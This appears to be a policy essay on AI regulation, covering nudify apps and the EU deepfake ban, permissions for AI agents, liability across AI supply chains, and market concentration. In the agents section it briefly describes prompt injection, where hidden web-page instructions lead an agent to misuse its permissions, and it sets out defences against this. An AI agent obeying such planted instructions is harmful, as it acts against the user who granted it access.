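The download figures overstate how many people made such images, because many of these apps also swap faces or animate photographs for fun. These other uses also make the apps hard to police from their descriptions. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps and found that 109 could produce fake nudes, though none openly advertised it, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. Apple and Google could catch more of these apps by testing them as the researchers did, giving each app a picture and asking for a fake nude.

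App stores would have to test apps again after approval, from ordinary phones and through the advertisements that real users see. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, uncovered a network of more than 400 apps and websites posing as things like pet-photo editors and language tutors. An app could load a hidden deepfake tool depending on the user's location, language and device. One trigger appeared to be installing the app through an advertisement on Facebook or Instagram, so a reviewer who opened it in the normal way would see only a pet-photo editor or language tutor.

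Apple and Google usually removed apps after journalists, researchers or officials had named them. They have also been more willing to remove obscure apps than to remove X, whose removal would do them far more harm. Store rules are therefore least reliable for the products with the most users, where a public regulator matters most.

### The EU's ban on nudify tools

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It bans selling a system for that purpose or without reasonable safeguards against it, and bans deployers from using one to make such content, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The safeguard requirement matters because it covers general image tools such as Grok, which were built for other purposes.

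On the first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports. It sent these requests for information under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on large platforms, and has not found that any of the companies broke the law.

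Nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites in the EU were still online that day, according to research by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation and the news site Indicator, reported by the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026). The ten sites had about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. When the researchers uploaded an AI-generated photograph to each site, none rejected it and five produced a nude image for free. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the operators had known since May that it was coming.

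A website doesn't need an app store, but it still depends on other companies. All ten sites used Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites. Eight let users log in with a Google account, and at least five accepted payment through companies such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. These companies may be easier for European officials to reach than an anonymous operator abroad. Civitai's removal of models of real people suggests that losing card payments can change a site's behaviour quickly, though it can also push users to another site.

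National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban on sexualized deepfakes. When it began, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators, fifteen months after the deadline for doing so, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Victims can also go directly to court.

### When the application acts for its user

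An AI agent uses a model to choose and carry out a series of actions with software tools. An agent with access to a bank customer's account can move her savings, rather than just tell her how to do it as a chatbot would. An agent's mistakes take effect immediately, so someone has to decide what it may do, how others can recognise it and what records it leaves.

Permissions already exist in a basic form. Many online services use a standard called OAuth, which lets a user give an application a digital token that allows certain actions, such as reading a calendar, without sharing her password. She can cancel the token later. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 and which is a common way to connect models to tools, can use the same method.

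These permissions are often too broad for an agent. Permission to send email allows an agent to reply to the dentist, but also to send 10,000 fraudulent messages. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page that cause an agent reading it to misuse a permission. The bank could limit the damage by capping agents' transfers at £100 a day and asking the customer to confirm any new payee, while still letting agents view balances freely. It can enforce those limits on its own servers whichever model the agent uses.

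The bank first has to know it is dealing with an agent. If the agent works through the customer's browser, the bank may see only her normal login. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent was disguised as an ordinary browser. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed identifiers for agents, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier could tell the bank which system was acting and who was responsible for it. It would need a digital signature, or a fraudster could copy it from a trusted agent.

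Logs have to come from more than one company. If an agent sends £5,000 to a stranger, the bank's records show the login and the payment, but only the agent's log might show that the agent had just read a malicious web page. But keeping every page an agent reads would create a detailed record of its user's life, so companies need limits on what they store and for how long.

The AI Act has no separate category for agents and does not require them to carry an identifier. From December 2027, its logging duties for high-risk systems will cover an agent that screens job applicants, but not one that books holidays. An agent would normally have to make clear that it is AI when it telephones a restaurant, but not when it fills in the restaurant's web form. Universal identifiers and shared logging standards are still proposals, so each bank, shop or email provider mostly sets its own terms for agents.

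### People who need no application

Rules on use have to reach millions of employers, clinics and small developers, and most regulators will hear about a problem only after it has hurt someone. Some harm can still be repaired at that point, since a wrongly fired employee may eventually get her job back, but a victim of fake nudes can't make everyone forget them. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, argued for banning the tools themselves because removing images after the harm is not nearly enough, according to *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*.

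Even a well-enforced ban on tools would miss people who run an open-weight image model on their own computers. The Next Web points out that when a regulator bans one product, the model it was built on stays available on hosting sites. The EU's ban on use would not normally reach these people either, because it applies to deployers, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

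Laws on publication can still apply to people who share the pictures, whichever tool they used. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent, or to threaten to do so. Platforms must remove the images within 48 hours of a victim's notice. CBS News notes that the act does not target the tools used to make them.

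## Who is responsible when harm arises across several layers?

Suppose a German clinic uses an assistant that drafts prescriptions from a doctor's notes. A software firm sells the assistant, which sends each note through an API to a model developer. The developer updates the model so that it gives shorter answers. The updated model sometimes leaves out how often the patient should take a drug, and the firm's software fills the gap with "daily". A patient with arthritis needs 15 milligrams of methotrexate once a week, but the assistant drafts a prescription for 15 milligrams daily. A busy doctor approves it, and in one week the patient takes seven times the intended dose.

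Shorter answers are harmless in most products and "daily" is right for many drugs, but combining them created the danger. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives this kind of interaction as one reason why responsibility fragments in AI supply chains. Companies also don't share what they know about risks, probably to protect commercial secrets, and may not realise they have created a risk.

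### What each company could see

Control, knowledge and legal duty often lie with different companies, as Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argued in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. A company usually knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". The clinic may never have heard of the model developer, and the developer doesn't know how the seller's software handles a missing word.

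| Company | What it could have known | What it could have tested | What it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | That the developer's servers were busy | Nothing relevant | Nothing, short of cutting off the service |
| Model developer | That the update shortened answers | General medical questions | A sudden change, by giving notice and keeping the old version available |
| Software seller | That its software turned a gap into "daily" | Its own prescriptions on the new model | The error, by rejecting any draft with no frequency |
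| Clinic | That arthritis patients take methotrexate weekly | A sample of drafts | The overdose, by reading the draft carefully |

The seller was in the best position to test the combination, but a small test could easily have missed the problem. If the updated model caused the error in one methotrexate draft in 200, a test with 50 such drafts had only a 22% chance of finding it. The seller would have needed about 600 drafts for a 95% chance. Counting gaps across all drugs would have worked better, because a seller with hundreds of clinics would have seen the number jump within a day.

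Cobbe and colleagues doubt that risk assessments suit these supply chains, because often no company knows enough about both how a model was made and how people use it. That is a good objection to asking the developer to foresee every use. It is a less convincing objection to asking the seller to assess risks, because the seller could have blocked incomplete prescriptions without knowing anything about the model's training.

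### How information gets lost

In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when companies pass explanations down a chain. They simulated suppliers with small neural networks, each passing its output to the next, and varied the chain's length and the number of suppliers at each step. They then explained the final decision in two ways, once using direct access to the whole system and once by combining each supplier's explanation of its own model.

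The two explanations grew further apart as the chain became longer or wider. Someone who followed the combined explanation to reverse a rejection would have had to change more about their application than necessary. For a single line of suppliers, the paper also proves a limit on the expected error:

error at the end ≤ C^(d−1) × error at the source + errors added along the way

Here d is the number of models in the line and C is a constant that depends on the models. If C were 2, a line of four models could multiply the original error by eight. The experiments used artificial data and one simple kind of explanation, so they don't show how large the error is in commercial products. But a clinic usually has much less information than the simulated companies did, perhaps only the seller's release notes.

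The paper's second case study examined base models designed to meet a fairness criterion. Companies that fine-tuned such a model could undo that design choice, but would do worse on other goals as a result. The seller of a medical assistant could face a similar problem if it tried to reverse an update with its own training.

Public records are little help in reconstructing a particular chain. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations. In a manual check of 50 relationships, 45 were correct on every field checked, four had sources the researchers could no longer check, and one had the wrong status. The map can show, for example, that ByteDance used OpenAI's models through Microsoft, but it leaves out private deals. A patient would also need to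 know which version of a model answered on a particular day.

### What the developer must tell the seller

The EU's AI Act requires model providers to give companies building on their models up-to-date information about the models' capabilities and limitations, and about details such as input and output formats. Providers may protect their trade secrets. Those that signed the Code of Practice also agreed to answer requests for more information, normally within 14 days.

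These duties would help the seller choose a model, but they don't expressly require the developer to announce an update in advance or keep the old version running. Two weeks is also a long time to wait for an answer if clinics are already using the new version.

For high-risk systems, the Act also requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The seller could use this requirement to ask for 60 days' notice of updates, though a small firm might not have the bargaining power to get it. The high-risk rules won't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028, but older medical-device rules already make the seller responsible for its product's safety, including the parts it buys.

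### What the patient could claim in Europe

The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable, so the patient would have to prove that the assistant was defective and caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product even when supplied over the internet, and the directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

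If the seller launched the assistant in January 2027, the patient would have a strong claim against the seller, because people are entitled to expect that a prescribing assistant won't turn a weekly dose into a daily one. The seller could not avoid liability by arguing that the assistant was safe at launch if the defect came from an update within the seller's control. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a product stays within a manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can still supply updates, including through a third party. A seller that let its assistant switch automatically to each new model would probably be responsible for the result.

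The developer could be liable as the maker of a defective component, but it would argue that a shorter answer is not a defect. The clinic supplies a service, so the patient would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim against it for failing to check the prescription.

Her own records would show the dose and the injury. She could also use EU data-protection law to ask the clinic who received her data. Cobbe and colleagues point out that an organisation that doesn't know who the recipients are may name only categories, such as "technology suppliers".

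Germany's new law helps the patient obtain evidence. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the seller to disclose relevant material, such as its tests and the logs of her prescription. If the seller refuses, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), the German parliament extended disclosure to third parties, so a court could also order the developer to produce evidence even if the patient has not sued it. But a third party may withhold trade secrets, and if it refuses to disclose evidence, the court does not presume a defect. The patient may therefore have a reason to sue the developer too, although in Germany she would risk paying its legal costs if she lost.

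Disclosure works only if the evidence still exists. If the developer deletes requests after 30 days and has retired the old model, experts may be unable to rerun the prescription request on both versions. Even if they can, they might have to run it hundreds of times to reproduce an occasional error.

The patient's rights also depend on where she lives and when the assistant went on sale. By June 2026, only about a third of member states had published draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The table shows the position in three countries.

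| Country | Latest confirmed step | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Published its act on 27 October 2026 | The new rules apply from 9 December |
| Sweden | A parliamentary committee backed the bill in November, with a vote planned for the 25th | The proposed start is 1 January 2027, after the EU deadline |
| Ireland | No draft law published by 4 December | The government said it would still meet the deadline |

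*Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026) gives the Swedish dates, and Matheson gives the Irish position. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. If the German seller had launched the assistant in November 2026, the old rules could still apply to an injury in 2028, unless a later change was large enough to make the assistant a new product.

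The UK is further behind. Its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI should count as products, but its final report is not due until late 2027.

### The directive that the EU withdrew

The Product Liability Directive does little for people whose losses are not injuries, property damage or lost data. A rejected jobseeker, for example, would have to use other laws. The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped people bring claims based on fault by letting courts, in some cases, order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume that a company's breach of duty had led to the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

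EU lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member of the European Parliament: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison is imperfect, because the revised product rules already cover exploding chargers and dangerous AI systems. It is harder to decide what to do about unfair decisions that cause no physical injury.

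Italy has made its own rules without waiting for the EU. Its Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence and a rebuttable presumption of causation, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. They can also claim directly from a liability insurer. The injured patient might therefore have an easier case against an Italian clinic than against a German one.

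### What she could claim in the United States

An American patient could sue the clinic for malpractice, since a doctor who relies on software still has to use reasonable care. A product-liability claim against the software's seller is less certain, because US courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* suggests this may be changing. A mother sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims about the app's design to proceed. The judge also let the mother pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component, based partly on its alleged role in integrating the model. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so neither a jury nor an appeals court decided those questions.

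Under the usual American rule, a component maker is liable if its component is defective, or if it played a substantial part in integrating the component into a product and the integration made the product defective. A developer that only sold API access to the prescription assistant's maker would have a much better defence than one whose engineers had helped design the assistant.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a jobseeker used a different legal theory to sue a supplier. A federal court in California allowed him to sue the maker of hiring software on the theory that it had acted as employers' agent, and in May 2025 it let his age-discrimination claim proceed as a collective action. Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, though they can still blame other companies.

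American plaintiffs can usually obtain more documents than European plaintiffs can, including from companies they haven't sued. But they often have to defeat a motion to dismiss first, and by then the useful logs may be gone.

### How contracts move the cost

AI providers commonly offer smaller customers non-negotiable standard contracts. Cobbe and colleagues found that these contracts let providers change or withdraw a service while disclaiming responsibility for what happens when customers use it. A customer that sells a product using the service can therefore bear much of the financial risk while the provider controls updates.

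Suppose the patient wins €900,000 from the seller. The seller asks the developer to contribute, but their contract limits the developer's liability to the past year's fees, which were €60,000. If the limit is valid, the seller or its insurer must pay at least €840,000. The EU directive prevents companies from using a contract to limit what they owe the patient, but it does not generally stop them from dividing the cost between themselves this way.

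This gives the patient another reason to sue the developer directly. If the seller goes bankrupt, she can't rely on its right to recover money from anyone else.

### Should companies that modify models have their own rules?

The seller could also have fine-tuned the model before putting it into the assistant. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) that modifications can undermine safety rules for the original developer. One study they cite found that fine-tuning on harmless data could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. In another, most of the improvements made after training raised benchmark performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

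The main argument against regulating these companies is that there are so many of them. When Williams and colleagues wrote, Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of which were apparently modified versions of other models. Start-ups could struggle with the cost of compliance, and a company with only API access to a model may be unable to see the effects of its changes. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modification had caused concrete harm, perhaps because the link is hard to prove.

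They recommend voluntary guidance and duties on original developers to limit dangerous modifications. For example, a developer might monitor fine-tuning through its API and stop a customer from training on chemical-weapons data. Regulators would add duties for companies that modify models only where those companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

This makes sense for closed models but much less for open-weight ones, whose developers can't monitor what others do with them. Liability partly fills this gap. Under the EU directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). The company can therefore be liable even if its fine-tuning falls far below the AI Act's threshold for becoming a model provider.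 But liability applies after the harm has happened, and a small company could never pay for a catastrophe.

### Who should bear the duty?

A long-standing answer in the economics of law is to give the duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose the seller's clinics produce 30,000 methotrexate drafts a year, one in 200 is wrong, and doctors and pharmacists catch 98% of the errors. Three patients a year would still take the wrong dose. If each suffered an injury costing €200,000, a €5,000 software check would prevent €600,000 of harm a year, so the seller should install it.

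The answer is less obvious for updates in general. A month's notice from the developer might prevent accidents in thousands of products, including some whose sellers would never have thought of the right check. A court examining one overdose could easily miss that wider benefit. It may also be able to identify the cheapest precaution only because it knows, after the accident, what went wrong.

Another option is to put the duty on whoever knows most. That would encourage the developer to share its test results, but in this case the developer knew only about the shorter answers and the seller knew only about the "daily" setting. A rule based only on actual knowledge would also reward companies for not investigating. Courts can reduce that problem by asking what a company should have known, but then they need to decide how much testing was reasonable.

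Under joint liability, the patient doesn't have to solve these problems. The EU directive lets her recover the full amount from any company liable for the same damage, and the companies can then argue about their shares. According to Jotwell's review of Cobbe and colleagues, some scholars have already proposed strict or enterprise liability for algorithmic systems because it is difficult to identify one responsible company. Enterprise liability would treat several companies as parts of one business.

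Joint liability can unfairly make a rich developer pay for a careless seller's mistake. Developers might respond by refusing to serve small medical firms. Joint liability also gives each company less reason to take care if it expects another to pay, and contractual limits can leave the wrong company with the final bill.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. These are good criteria for sharing the cost between companies, but an injured patient would struggle to prove them, so joint liability is the better rule for her claim. The companies could then use the four criteria to divide the bill, with limits on contracts that shift almost all of it to a firm with no control over updates. Small sellers would still need compulsory insurance, since a patient would recover little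 if the liable company had no money.

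## What changes when one company owns several layers?

If a single company had run the servers, the model and the prescribing software, the patient who took too much methotrexate would have had only one company to sue, and that company would have held all the logs. Owning several layers can make a company easier to hold responsible, but it can also make it harder for any authority to control.

### Why concentration helps and harms oversight

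A regulator that supervises five companies can get to know each one, send inspectors and notice when a report is missing, which it couldn't do with 5,000. US export controls depend on having so few companies to supervise, since one manufacturer makes almost every advanced chip.

A company that controls several layers can favour its own products, for example by giving its own researchers the newest chips and making rivals wait. It can also resist rules, as Nvidia did in 2025 when it helped to get the GAIN AI Act dropped. And it can become the only practical enforcer. American officials have no system of their own for locating exported chips, so they may have to audit Nvidia's customers with Nvidia's software. A government that depends on a company for enforcement has a reason to go easy on it.

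### The antimonopoly argument

Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to change the structure of the market before companies abuse it. They doubt that antitrust lawsuits are enough, because a court may act only after the damage is done. They also reject the claim that AI changes too fast to regulate. New models appear every few months, but applications still depend on models, models on clouds, and clouds on chips.

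The strongest tool for limiting ownership across layers is structural separation, which bars a company in one line of business from entering another. In 1906 the Hepburn Act stopped American railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so they could not favour their own cargo. A similar law for AI could let Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power but not sell models or applications that run on it. Compliance would be easy to check, because regulators would only need to establish whether a company owns such a business.

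A non-discrimination rule is milder than separation. Suppose a cloud company receives 100,000 new chips and its own model team wants all of them. The team would have to pay the published price and join the same queue as outside developers. A regulator would have to check the queue, the prices and the quality of service. The outside developers would be the first to notice cheating, but they might be afraid to report a company they depend on. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore consider separation easier to enforce. They would still add a non-discrimination rule in some markets, since a separated cloud company could overcharge customers or turn them away.

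They also propose interoperability rules, which would make it easier to switch cloud providers, much as being able to keep a phone number makes it easier to switch phone companies. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman also proposes public cloud services, so that governments don't depend on a few contractors.

Industrial policy can help or hurt competition. In 2022 the United States committed $52.7 billion to its chip industry. It wanted at least two large clusters of advanced factories but did not require different companies to run them, and subsidies for the leading firms could extend their lead.

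Narechania and Sitaraman don't expect open-source models to solve the problem, because cloud companies can profit from other people's free software. In 2019, for example, Amazon launched a paid database service based on the open-source database MongoDB.

### Is there enough competition already?

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for technology firms including Amazon, Google and Meta, argues against intervention. Its *Intense Competition Across the AI Stack* (2025) counts at least 94 companies that have together built more than 250 foundation models since 2018, over half of them under open licences. It also reports that start-ups designing AI chips raised about $8 billion in each of 2021 and 2022.

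CCIA's best argument is that competition in one layer limits power in another. A developer that overcharges for its model can lose customers to an open model on another company's cloud, and cloud companies design their own chips to avoid depending on one supplier. CCIA warns that a blanket ban on owning several layers could prevent this kind of competition.

Google supplied about a quarter of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, so a law that kept cloud companies out of chip design would have removed Nvidia's largest competitor. Narechania and Sitaraman allow for this, saying that a regulator could leave chips and clouds together and separate both from models and applications.

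The count of models is less persuasive, because most of those 94 companies could not afford to train a frontier model. CCIA's example of a promising chip start-up, Groq, is also less convincing now. Nvidia agreed in 2025 to license Groq's technology and hire its engineers, and the US Justice Department has examined the deal, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*. Investigators have explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered more of its AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If it did, it was using its power over a scarce product to win sales of others, as the antimonopoly argument predicts.

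The Justice Department's investigation began under President Biden and was still open in October 2026, but it may never lead to a lawsuit. Other authorities have also found more grounds for concern than proof of abuse. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority identified over 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It worried that companies that control essential inputs could withhold them from rivals, but it had taken no formal action by December 2025, according to *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025). France's competition authority was concerned about the industry's reliance on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which makes it costly to switch to another company's chips.

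### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts more than 3 million models, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia said it would expand the platform and strengthen its infrastructure. The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, which Estrada (2026) takes as a sign that Nvidia values Hugging Face's central position in open-source AI more than its current business. On 4 December Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

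Nvidia promised that developers would not need its chips to use Hugging Face and that the site would keep supporting other chipmakers. Critics quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia could keep that promise and still make models run fastest on its own hardware. Rival chip designers use Hugging Face to test and improve their products and may not want to do so on a competitor's site. The Justice Department wants to know whether owning the site would let Nvidia control one of the main routes by which AI models reach developers, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

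Jensen Huang made the promises as Nvidia's chief executive and resigned in November, as Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports. If a competition authority made the same promises a condition of approval, they would bind his successors too.

European officials may struggle to impose such a condition. Hugging Face earns about $150 million a year, probably too little to trigger an automatic review by the European Commission, though a national authority might be able to refer the deal to the Commission. Italy referred Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai, which the Commission cleared in December 2024.

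If the Commission did review the Hugging Face deal, it could cite a judgment by the EU's General Court of 9 September 2026. The court upheld a ban on a merger between two travel companies in different markets because the merger would have entrenched the buyer's dominance, even though it would have added less than 1% to the buyer's market share (National Law Review, *Brussels Regulatory Brief*, 2026).

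The purchase would also complicate a rule written only for model hubs, such as one requiring them to remove models built for making fake nudes. Hugging Face doesn't sell chips, but its new owner, Nvidia, would earn money from the hardware people buy to run the models they download. Nvidia has also signed an open letter against undue limits on open-weight models. It could afford much better moderation than Hugging Face can, but would have less reason to want strict rules.

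Nvidia also needs export licences from the US government. Officials could use these as leverage to get a Chinese model removed from Hugging Face, even if no law on model hubs gave them the power to order it. Requiring hubs to publish their reasons for each removal would make such pressure easier to detect.

### OpenAI, SpaceX and Cursor

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor on 14 August 2026. SpaceX already owned xAI, which develops the Grok models, so Cursor, an OpenAI customer, now belonged to one of OpenAI's competitors. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November.

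OpenAI decided to pull its models from Cursor after SpaceX acquired the company. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* said OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The violation was distillation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

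The concern was reasonable, because a coding tool can record the answers that pass through it, and its owner could train a model on them. But the cutoff would also have made a rival's product less useful. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, Cursor's chief executive said he had trusted OpenAI to provide "neutral infrastructure", although OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Users could have kept access to those models with their own API keys or through clouds such as Microsoft's. Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, which supports CCIA's view that customers have alternatives.

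OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended the November deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). OpenAI said the agreement includes stronger protections for its models and their outputs. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that the companies gave almost no details, so outsiders can't judge whether these protections solve the problem OpenAI described in August.

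The dispute exposes a weakness in customer checks at the API. Cursor's software and users were the same on 15 August as on 13 August, but its owner now had a motive to copy OpenAI's models. A know-your-customer rule would have to require a new check whenever a customer's ownership changes. A non-discrimination rule would need an exception for customers likely to break the terms, and an independent body to decide whether a provider was using that exception to hurt a competitor.

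### Google at every layer

Google operates at every layer, from chips to the Gemini app, and also rents computing power to OpenAI, whose ChatGPT competes with Gemini.

Rules that depend on a sale between two companies may not cover what happens inside Google. Customer checks by cloud providers have this weakness. A duty to report API sales would have it too, and could leave out requests from the Gemini app, because Google doesn't have to sell itself access. Regulators can avoid both gaps by attaching duties to an activity, such as a large training run, instead of a sale.

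Google decides which AI apps many phone users can install through Google Play, and it also has its own chatbot, Gemini. A government that asks Google to remove unsafe chatbots from the store gives the company an excuse to be strict with Gemini's competitors.

An American judge found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. In September 2025, he barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app, so that it could not use the same kind of contract to dominate chatbots. He did not make Google sell its Chrome browser.

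Google's structure also helps investigators. If Gemini gave a dangerous answer in Google's own app, one company would hold the records of the request, the model version and the servers.

### When competition and safety policy conflict

Competition policy usually tries to let more companies into a market, which gives regulators more companies to supervise. Anthropic now offers Mythos 5 only to approved users, and a strict open-access rule could force the company to sell it to anyone who could pay. If the law instead helped ten new providers enter the market, a criminal would need only one of them to have weak safeguards.

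Safety rules can protect the leading companies from competition. If testing, audits and legal advice cost a developer $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million. California avoids much of this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. Licences and trusted-partner schemes are riskier for competition, because officials may find it easier to approve companies they already know.

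Competition law can also hinder cooperation on safety. If five developers agreed to delay their next models, or to refuse the same customers, they could be accused of running a cartel. A government could set the delay itself or approve a narrow agreement in advance, and publish the terms so that the companies could not use the agreement or delay to keep prices high.

The two aims fit together better at the cloud layer. Heim and colleagues want cloud operators to check developers' claims about their training runs, which works poorly when the operator and the developer are the same company. Structural separation would make the operator independent, though it would still need the developer's business. This makes the cloud a better place to start than frontier models, where forced access could give more people dangerous capabilities.

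### Dependence on another country's stack

Governments also worry about which country controls each layer. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme for exporting "full-stack" American AI packages, which combine chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications. Groups of companies can propose packages and seek federal loans or guarantees. The department announced the programme that October and asked industry how it should work.

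The programme aims to keep other countries using American technology instead of Chinese alternatives. Several companies can assemble a package jointly, but the programme suits firms that already own several layers, so it works against structural separation. A foreign buyer gets a system whose parts work together, but the US government gets several ways to cut that buyer off. Officials can refuse a chip licence or order a developer to stop serving foreign customers, as they did with Anthropic in June 2026.

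The European Commission announced plans in April 2025 for up to five AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It also planned a Cloud and AI Development Act, meant to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. These plans would make Europe less dependent on American clouds but not on American chips.

In November 2026 Europe still had no alternative of its own to Nvidia, according to Știrile ProTV's *Europa nu are alternative la Nvidia*. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the EU's latest chip plan, said the United States dominates chip design almost completely. The European owner of a data centre full of Nvidia chips would still need American permission to rent many of them to a Chinese company. European governments are also courting Nvidia for investment while competition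 authorities examine its conduct. Kirkwood warns that seeking this investment could undermine the antitrust cases.
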